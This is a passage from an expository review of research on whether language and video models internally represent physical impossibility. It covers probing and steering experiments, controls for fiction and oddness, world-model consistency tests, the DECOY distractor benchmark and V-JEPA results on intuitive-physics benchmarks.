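| What the direction tracks | House, doughnut | House, windowpane | Misty land, doughnut | Misty land, windowpane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impossibility in the real world | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Impossibility in the world of the story | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fictional style | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

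Either of the first two patterns would be interesting. The first row matches the definitions used here, under which a marble that passes through solid glass is impossible whatever the story says. A model whose hidden states followed the second row would be adjusting to new laws of nature, as a reader of fantasy does. Only the third row would mean that the experimenter had found the wrong property. An experimenter who compared only the two sentences about the house could not tell the three patterns apart.

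Nobody appears to have run this control for impossibility, but research on truth suggests what to expect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) computed a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers in Gemma 3 models. They then placed questions after various conversations and stories. After a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, the projections in the 27-billion-parameter model hardly changed. After a conversation in which the model appeared to describe the powers of chakras and call itself a god, factual and non-factual answers about chakras swapped sides, while answers to unrelated science questions mostly stayed where they were.

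So an explicit story may change the gap between the doughnut and the windowpane only slightly, while a request to play a wizard may change it more. The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change. An experimenter should therefore run the fantasy control on every model instead of assuming that a result from a small one carries over.

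Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found less change under role-play. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, they prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play characters such as Charles Darwin. The model took on the identity every time they asked about it, but they found little change in its internal representation of truth. The truth probe's scores fell less for false statements the character would have believed, such as a claim about the aether that physicists once thought carried light, than for false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. A role can therefore affect some statements more than others even when the overall change is small.

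That comparison would improve the fantasy control. In the land of misty glass, a marble may pass through a windowpane, but a brick that stays in the air after the builder lets go of it is still a violation. If the projections of both events drop towards those of possible events, the fantasy setting lowers the projections of strange events in general. If only the marble event's projection drops, the model is applying the particular rule that the story changed.

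### Whether the model uses the direction

A direction could pass all these checks and still have no effect on the model's output, because hidden states contain a lot of information about the text that later layers may not use. To test whether the model uses a direction, researchers change the hidden states along it and check whether the output changes.

Lepori and colleagues tried this with Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). They wrote 30 unfinished sentences and had each model continue them, first normally and then with a modal difference vector, multiplied by five, added to the hidden states at every token. They used three vectors, from probable to improbable, from probable to impossible, and from probable to inconceivable. For "Someone measured the furniture using a", Gemma's normal continuations included "tape measure". Its continuations with the three vectors included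 "3D scanner", "telescope" and "word".

Other continuations did not fit the category of their vector. With the vector for impossible events, Gemma also wrote about measuring the furniture with a laser, which is an ordinary method. With the vector for inconceivable events, Llama wrote about hitting a ball with a bat and destroying a building with a weapon. Lepori and colleagues also measured the overall effect of steering by calculating the surprisal of the steered text, which is higher when the unsteered model assigns the text a lower probability. Surprisal was lowest without steering and rose from the improbable to the impossible to the inconceivable vector, the same order that Hu and colleagues had found for their endings.

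Lepori and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and there are good reasons to agree:

- The unsteered continuations were among the model's own most probable ones, so almost any disturbance would have made the text more surprising.
- The three vectors may differ in length. If the inconceivable vector is the longest, multiplying each by five disturbs the model most in that condition, whatever the vector represents.
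- They compared steering only with no steering, not with random vectors of the same length.
- Nobody rated whether the steered sentences described impossible events.
- They did not steer with the vector from improbable to impossible, which is the one that the physics test uses.

The missing comparison with random vectors can change the conclusion. When Sahoo and colleagues steered Qwen3 from one type of reasoning towards another, their measure of success was 40.0%, which might have looked like an effect. But random directions of the same strength averaged 31.7%. They calculated

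*p = (k + 1)/(N + 1)*

where *N* is the number of random directions and *k* is the number that did at least as well as the real one. With 20 random directions, they got *p* = 0.286, which means that five of the 20 matched or beat the real direction. A physics test with ten violation types and a threshold of 0.5% for each would need at least 199 random directions, because even a direction that beats them all gets a *p* of 1/(*N* + 1).

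A stronger experiment would steer the model while it processes a sentence, not while it writes one. The experimenter would add the direction from improbable to impossible at the full stop of the doughnut sentence, subtract it at the full stop of the windowpane sentence, and ask the model each time whether the event could happen. If the model uses the direction, the first answer should move towards "no" and the second towards "yes", and both shifts should be larger than those random directions produce. Directions for oddness and falsehood would also be useful comparisons. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) similarly moves the hidden state of a premise and checks whether the probability of a related hypothesis changes as it should.

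### A readable property without a dedicated feature

A model may have no component dedicated to a property, even if that property affects its output. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for dedicated detectors of grammatical violations in six models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their test sentences covered 13 phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement. For each phenomenon, they used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active on ungrammatical sentences than on their grammatical counterparts. They then set those features to zero and compared the resulting change in each sentence's probability with the change from zeroing the same number of random features.

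A real detector of violations should lower the probability of bad sentences without changing the probability of good ones. Hardy and Padó turned this into three criteria and required all of them to hold at the same layer.

| Criterion | Phenomena that met it, out of 13 |
| --- | --- |
| Removing the features makes ungrammatical sentences more probable | 6 to 13, depending on the model |
| It leaves grammatical sentences almost unchanged | 0 to 6 |
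| It helps ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones | 1 to 5 |
| All three at the same layer | 1 in GPT-2, none in the other five models |

The candidate features usually failed because they were not specific to violations. For example, when 15 candidate features for broken selectional restrictions were removed from GPT-2, the log-probability of sentences with such errors rose by 0.43 on average, while removing random features had almost no effect. But removing the candidates also raised the log-probability of the correct sentences by 0.22, about half as much.

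Li and Kim could nevertheless read grammaticality from the hidden states of all 25 of their models, including the same small version of GPT-2. The two studies are compatible because a linear direction can separate the sentences well by combining small contributions from hundreds of features that also have other functions. Li and Kim tested whether the hidden states contain the information, while Hardy and Padó looked for a few features dedicated to it. The negative result may also be due more to the sparse autoencoders than to the models. Hardy and Padó note that the autoencoders may have merged the relevant features into others, or that the signal may be spread over several layers.

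Lee's features for paradox illustrate the opposite risk, of finding a detector too easily. One feature was active on three of the 32 paradox prompts (9%) and on no prompts of any other kind. But Lee used the same 85 prompts to choose the feature and to measure how selective it was. Three rewordings of a single puzzle could have produced that result, and Lee presents the feature only as a candidate.

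An experimenter claiming to have found a dedicated feature for physical impossibility would have to adapt Hardy and Padó's criteria by replacing the grammatical sentence with the improbable event. Removing the feature should make the windowpane sentence more probable and leave the doughnut sentence almost unchanged. If both became more probable, the feature would be responding to strange events in general.

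## What the results could say about a model's grasp of physics

Suppose a model gets nearly every solidity pair right, the regression classifies the impossible sentences as impossible, and the scores stay high under the controls for oddness, falsehood and fiction. Very different kinds of knowledge could still produce that result.

The model may have learned general principles that apply to any object, such as the rule that solid things do not pass through one another. It may instead have learned a huge number of separate facts, such as that marbles bounce off windows, bricks fall and tea cools. Or it may have learned how people write about the impossible. Descriptions of something passing through glass without breaking it are mostly about ghosts, magic or conjuring tricks, and the controls for fictional style cover only the signs of fantasy that the experimenter thought of.

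These readings differ by degree. Facts about marbles extend easily to beads and ball bearings, so a model with enough facts would behave much as if it had a principle. Learning separate facts would also be humanlike, since infants learn about walls, containers and covers one at a time. But the readings predict different failures, which an experimenter can look for with new sentences.

### Invented words and locked trunks

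The simplest change is to use objects that rarely occur together in text: "Without leaving a mark, the chess pawn passed through the napkin ring (or the frying pan)." If the solidity score is as high for pawns and frying pans as for marbles and windowpanes, the model does not depend on facts about particular pairs of objects, though it might still depend on facts about individual objects, such as frying pans.

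Invented words remove those facts too. The experimenter defines a made-up word and then uses it to describe an event:

| Definition | Without leaving a mark, the marble passed through the torvel. | Lifted off the table, the torvel still held a litre of water. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A torvel is a steel bowl with a large hole in the bottom. | Possible | Impossible |
| A torvel is a steel bowl with a large dent in the bottom. | Impossible | Possible |

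Nobody has written about torvels, so the model has to combine the definition with the event. Pairing every definition with every event cancels the effects of single words, as it did for the steel ball and the cork, but not the tendency of "hole" to occur with "passed through". Some definitions should therefore describe the shape in less familiar terms.

A harder test uses a story that is impossible even though each sentence is plausible on its own: "The ball lay inside the trunk. The porter locked the trunk and took it from Paris to Rome, where it stayed locked. The ball was still in Paris." Replacing "inside" with "beside" makes the story possible. To mark the last sentence of the original as impossible, the model has to track the ball's location and infer that the ball couldn't have left the locked trunk.

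Related evidence suggests that some models would struggle with this. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tested whether the probabilities that models assign to related statements are logically consistent, using open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The probabilities were often inconsistent, especially when the rule involved negation or spatial exclusivity, and larger models were not always more consistent. According to the paper, this does not mean that larger models reason worse overall. Hidden states might be more consistent than probabilities, but a high score on single sentences does not guarantee that a model would handle the trunk example.

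The experimenter can also change a law in the prompt, for example by saying that in a certain valley, things fall upwards when nobody is holding them. A brick that rises past the treetops is then behaving normally, while one that drops to the ground is breaking the local law. *Operator-Mismatch Contrastive Learning for World-Relative Trajectory Coherence* (2026) draws the same distinction for models that predict moving objects. A predicted future can obey the rule that governs the present scene, only some other rule, or none. A model with general principles should be able to replace one rule and keep the others, so it should still treat a brick passing through a roof in the valley as impossible.

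*PhysLang*, a benchmark presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, ran a similar test on small neural networks, using 2,000 short simulated episodes with rules such as "red blocks are heavy". When two rules contradicted each other, all five types of network predicted something in between. Shuffling the language raised their errors by 50–296%, which *PhysLang* treats as a sign of fragile correlations. However, a network that properly used the rules would also do worse without them. These networks are far simpler than a large language model, but a language model could fail in the same way, by representing both the rising and the falling bricks in the valley as halfway between possible and impossible.

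| Test | General principles | Separate facts | Habits of writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare pairings of objects | Score stays high | Score drops | Score stays high if the wording is familiar |
| Invented words | Hole and dent reverse the result | Little difference between hole and dent | Little difference between hole and dent |
| Locked trunk | "Inside" lies well beyond "beside" | Little or no gap | Little or no gap |
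| Changed law | The falling brick becomes the violation | The rising brick remains the violation | Both bricks resemble fantasy |

A failure in the last row is hard to interpret, because the valley should not affect a direction that represents impossibility in the real world. The experimenter should therefore also ask the model which brick could behave that way in the valley.

### Constraints of the world, or of language

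In Brown University's April 2026 announcement, Lepori said there were signs that the models had picked up "something like the causal constraints of the real world". He added that the models' internal states predict how people judge such events.

The results support only cautious claims about a model's grasp of physics. Lepori and colleagues describe a world model as a set of causal principles that a model uses to represent the world and make inferences about it. They say it must represent not only the state of the world but also the principles that explain how things change. Their vectors show that hidden states separate kinds of sentences. Causal principles would produce that separation, but patterns in how people write might produce it too. Agreement with human judgments cannot show which explanation is right, because people who share those judgments wrote the text the model learned from.

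A more modest position is that, for a model trained only on text, a possible event is one that fits the constraints found in language. Many of those constraints would be physical, since people mostly write about things that can happen. They could also be quite general. A rule about solidity inferred from millions of sentences may cover as many objects as one inferred from watching marbles. But a child who expects a ball to pass through a wall soon sees it bounce, whereas only more text can correct the model during training, so a mistake that most writers share is likely to survive.

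Lepori and colleagues describe models as deriving intuitive theories from raw text, which is compatible with either position. The difference may hardly matter for judging whether a story makes sense. It matters more for a robot, because real marbles may not behave as writers expect.

### A map with impossible streets

Sceptics can point to Michaelov and colleagues' finding that sentence probabilities were unreliable when the impossible ending suited the topic. A deeper challenge is that some models perform their task almost perfectly without a coherent picture of the world.

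*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a modified game of Connect 4 to explain how this can happen. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if the column still has room. With 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move from more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board. So accuracy on the next step can be a very weak test of what a model represents.

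They then trained models on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan. One learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. Almost every turn that either model predicted was legal. A linear probe on the hidden states identified the current intersection 91% of the time for the shortest-route model and 99% for the random-walk model. But when two routes with the same destination reached the same intersection, the models often predicted that different turns could follow each route. On a measure of this consistency, where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. A map reconstructed from the random-walk model's directions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist.

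The shortest-route model was also fragile. Replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones reduced its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model still produced 97% valid routes with half of its turns replaced, perhaps because it had learned from pointless detours as well as sensible journeys. So an imperfect map does not always make a model fragile, and the training data matter a great deal.

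Vafa and colleagues found similar inconsistency in large language models. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle in which the clues fixed where three people sat. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and scored only 0.21 for consistency.

Other researchers are more optimistic about world models. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes work arguing that models trained on records of chess games develop world models consistent with the rules, but also work finding that a model of the board game Othello has a fragmented one. It warns that probes can make a world model look sound when it is not. It looks instead for sequences that expose errors, and it avoids the cut-offs that Vafa and colleagues needed to decide which continuations a model allows.

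The consistency test would transfer well to physics. "The cat knocked the ball off the table" and "The ball rolled off the table" leave the ball in much the same place, so the model should represent a floating ball as about equally close to "impossible" after either sentence. If the two results differed widely, the model would be reacting more to the wording of the story than to the position of the ball.

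### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

A later study moved from streets to planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. Its predictions of where the planets would go next were almost perfect, with an *R²* above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). The researchers then trained it further on a small number of examples to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law is

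*F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²*

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m₁*)), which does not depend on distance. When the search used the predictions of a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered the correct law.

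Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it uses separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. The failure to find one law matters more than the five formulas, because a formula search on inaccurate answers will nearly always return a strange formula.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the earlier study encoded positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead trained models on continuous coordinates, with some noise added for stability, and varied how many past positions each model could use.

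| Past positions available | How well a linear probe recovers the force (*R²*) | How well it recovers the shape of the orbit (*R²*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

Given only two positions, the model computed something very close to Newton's force. Given 100, it fitted an ellipse to the whole path and continued the curve, consistent with Kepler's laws. The same kind of network can therefore learn either description. But the ellipse-fitting models predicted more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would not favor the force. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model.

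A rule can be general without representing the forces behind what it predicts. An ellipse compactly describes the orbit of every planet in the data, which makes it far more than a list of facts. It would still fail if gravity followed a different law, whereas a model that computed forces would need to change only one formula. A language model might likewise have a rule that dropped things end up on the floor without representing weight or support. Tests with rare objects would not reveal this limitation, but the valley where things fall upwards might.

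Further training on a new task could also help, as it did with the planets. An experimenter could use a few sentences about marbles to train a language model to write "zig" after violations of solidity and "zag" after the matching possible events, then test it on sentences about pawns and frying pans. If the model had organised its knowledge around solidity, it should label the new sentences correctly too.

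### Recognising a violation and using physics

A person can know that bricks do not float and still fail a physics exam. The steering experiments on text test whether a direction affects what a language model writes. They do not test whether the model applies the right physical quantities to a problem.

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, studied it with a benchmark called DECOY, released in November 2026. One problem gives an object's mass as 2 kg and its speed as 6 m/s, mentions that the laboratory floor has an area of 10 m², and asks for the kinetic energy. The answer is

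*½mv² = ½ × 2 × 6² = 36 joules*

and the floor has nothing to do with it. Three other versions change the area to 20, 40 and 80 m². Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, gave the right answer to all four. Yet the probability it assigned to that answer was about 2.8 times lower with the largest floor than with the smallest.

DECOY has 155 families of four such problems. For each family, algebra software confirms that the changing detail cannot affect the answer. Mishra and colleagues measured sensitivity as the largest drop in the log-probability of the correct answer *y*, compared with the base version of the problem:

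*S = max over j of [log p(y | base version) − log p(y | version j)]*

They called a family sensitive if *S* was at least 0.5, meaning the probability fell by a factor of at least about 1.65. They fixed this threshold before training any probes and labelled 140 families.

| Model | Sensitive families |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained for reasoning | 27.1% |
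| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9% |

The largest effects came from irrelevant numbers that nearly matched the answer. In one problem, the correct torque was 6.928 newton-metres, and the text mentioned a torque of 6.9 on an unconnected system. The probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of more than 20,000.

Only 25 families were sensitive for both Qwen and Llama, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that sensitivity depends on the combination of model and problem. But the models would share only about 16 families if their sensitivities were unrelated, so some problems seem to be distracting regardless of the model. The measure also takes the worst of three comparisons, which makes small fluctuations more likely to cross the threshold. It records a loss of confidence, which does not necessarily mean a wrong answer.

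Qwen's hidden states partly predicted, before it answered, whether a family was sensitive or stable. A linear probe at layer 18 ranked a random sensitive family above a random stable one 76.0% of the time. A much simpler predictor, based on how uncertain the model was about its next token, did so 72.7% of the time, and the difference could easily be due to chance. When whole areas of physics were held out, the probe's performance was indistinguishable from the results with shuffled labels, so it may work only on problems like those in its training data.

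They also looked for the cause by disabling attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In 20 strongly sensitive families, disabling four heads at layer 16 removed the drop in confidence and usually reversed it. One head accounted for nearly all the effect. Random disturbances of the same size removed only about 2% of the drop, and accuracy on 40 other families stayed at about 70%. This is good evidence that the head helps the distractor influence Qwen's answer. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama or the DeepSeek model at the places tested, so it has not revealed a general mechanism.

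These results show that the formula for kinetic energy is not the only thing affecting Qwen's confidence. They don't show that Qwen lacks the formula, since it usually has to use something like it to get the answer. DECOY does not test impossible events, and nobody appears to have run both DECOY and a test of impossible events on the same model. Qwen2.5-7B would be a natural choice because researchers can inspect its hidden states. If it represented floating bricks as impossible but was still influenced by the floor area, that would show that a model can recognise a physical violation without relying only on the relevant physics to solve a problem.

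### When the violation is on screen

Video models offer a useful comparison because a clip of a marble passing through a wall does not depend on how people write about marbles. Meta's V-JEPA learns by predicting hidden parts of ordinary videos in its own internal representation rather than pixel by pixel. Garrido and colleagues measured the model's surprise, which is the distance between the representation it predicted and the one it computed from what happened next. Given one possible and one impossible clip, the model is correct if its surprise is higher for the impossible one.

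V-JEPA got 98% of pairs right on a benchmark called IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Results for a somewhat smaller version show why an average is not enough:

| Principle | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanence | 85.7% | 70.7% | 72.1% |
| Continuity | 86.3% | 65.0% | Not reported |
| Constancy of shape | 83.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Support | Not reported | 98.1% | Not reported |
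| Gravity | Not reported | 74.9% | No reliable gain |
| Inertia | Not reported | 62.0% | Not reported |
| Solidity | Not reported | No reliable gain | No reliable gain |

"No reliable gain" means that the model did not clearly beat untrained networks. Gravity appears in both groups of results, depending on which clips the researchers used. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the model's frame rate limits it when objects interact or when it has to remember an earlier event. A low score for solidity may therefore reflect what the model can follow on screen as much as what it has learned about solid objects. Text avoids that problem because a researcher can write that the marble went through the glass.

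IntPhys 2 is a harder test of the same abilities, with 1,416 realistic videos covering permanence, constancy, continuity and solidity. It crosses its clips much as the torvel items cross their definitions. A ball rolling straight on is possible when the path is clear and impossible when a brick is in the way. Bordes and colleagues reported these accuracies in 2025:

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, overall | IntPhys 2, held-out videos |
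| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Not reported | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |

V-JEPA's scores fell from almost perfect to barely above chance when the scenes became more realistic and the camera moved. A language model could show the same pattern, with high scores on short sentences about marbles and low ones on the locked trunk. The V-JEPA results are more than a year old and are weak evidence about the newest video models.

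Training on more video may not be enough for a model to learn intuitive physics. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of recordings from cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2, which had learned from more than a million hours of video, scored 52% in the same evaluation. Su and colleagues suggest that models may also need information about movement and action, since children learn partly by pushing and dropping things. They acknowledge that 472 hours is much less than a child sees, so their own model's failure is weak evidence, but a shortage of video is a less likely explanation for V-JEPA 2's failure.

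Models that combine video with text can also have information without using it well. *Pixels to Principles* tested open models with up to 78 billion parameters and found that none exceeded 54% on GRASP, where people score about 80%. Probes could still distinguish possible from impossible GRASP clips using the output of the part that processes images, but the language part did not make good use of that information. On IntPhys 2 even the probes were at chance, so the problem there starts before the language part.

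The steering results for video are less impressive than they sound. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* trained a linear probe on VideoMAE, a model that learns by filling in missing patches of video, and got 70.1% accuracy at layer 5. The study then added the probe's direction to the hidden states, and the probe's estimate that a clip was impossible rose to 1.0. Subtracting the direction took it to 0. But the probe that judged the result was the same one that supplied the direction. If *w* is the list of the probe's weights and *v* = *w*/|*w*| is the direction, then adding α times *v* gives

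*w · (h + αv) = w · h + α|w|*

so a large enough α must drive the estimate to 1.0, whatever the probe has learned. For the same reason, the study's finding that steering after layer 5 has no effect does not locate physics in the earlier layers. Nothing added at layer 6 can change a reading taken at layer 5. Steering before layer 5 also changed the estimate, which the formula does not guarantee, but the study did not compare this with the effect of random directions.

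The study also found that the directions for permanence, continuity and solidity were 76° to 86° apart, and concluded that the model encodes the three principles separately. But each direction has 768 dimensions, and only about 100 clips were available to train it, so noise alone could produce these angles even if the model used the same direction for all three.

### The limit of scale and access

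The largest model Lepori and colleagues studied has 13 billion parameters. DECOY extends hidden-state work on physics to a 32-billion-parameter model, and researchers have probed models with about 70 billion parameters for other properties, such as truth. Outsiders could run the test of physical violations on open models of that size, but not on the strongest models of late 2026, whose weights are closed.

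Results from smaller models may not hold for larger ones. Modal difference vectors became more accurate with scale, but sentence probabilities did not become reliably more consistent. A larger model could also pass either by storing more facts or by learning better principles.

Outsiders have to judge a closed model's grasp of physics from what it writes. In *World Models in Words*, Bourigault (2026) asked seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (both since overtaken by newer models), about pictures of physical scenes. Each model had to describe the initial state, the change and the resulting state before answering. A program then checked whether the description obeyed physics and agreed with the answer. For example, a description is invalid if it says that the net force points right and the object accelerates left.

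Between 18% and 42% of the models' correct answers came with an invalid description. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 76% of its answers correct and 18% of those accompanied by an invalid description. Some descriptions were invalid because the model misread the picture, so the figures do not measure physical understanding alone. Bourigault also does not claim that the descriptions reveal how a model computed its answer.

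Researchers can ask a closed model about the locked trunk, the torvel and the upside-down valley. Good answers would count against the idea that it has learned only isolated facts or habits of writing. But a model that writes out its reasoning can work through the trunk story one step at a time, so its answer would not show whether it had represented the ball in Paris as impossible when it first processed the sentence. To find that out, the developer would have to run the test on the hidden states or give outside researchers access to them.
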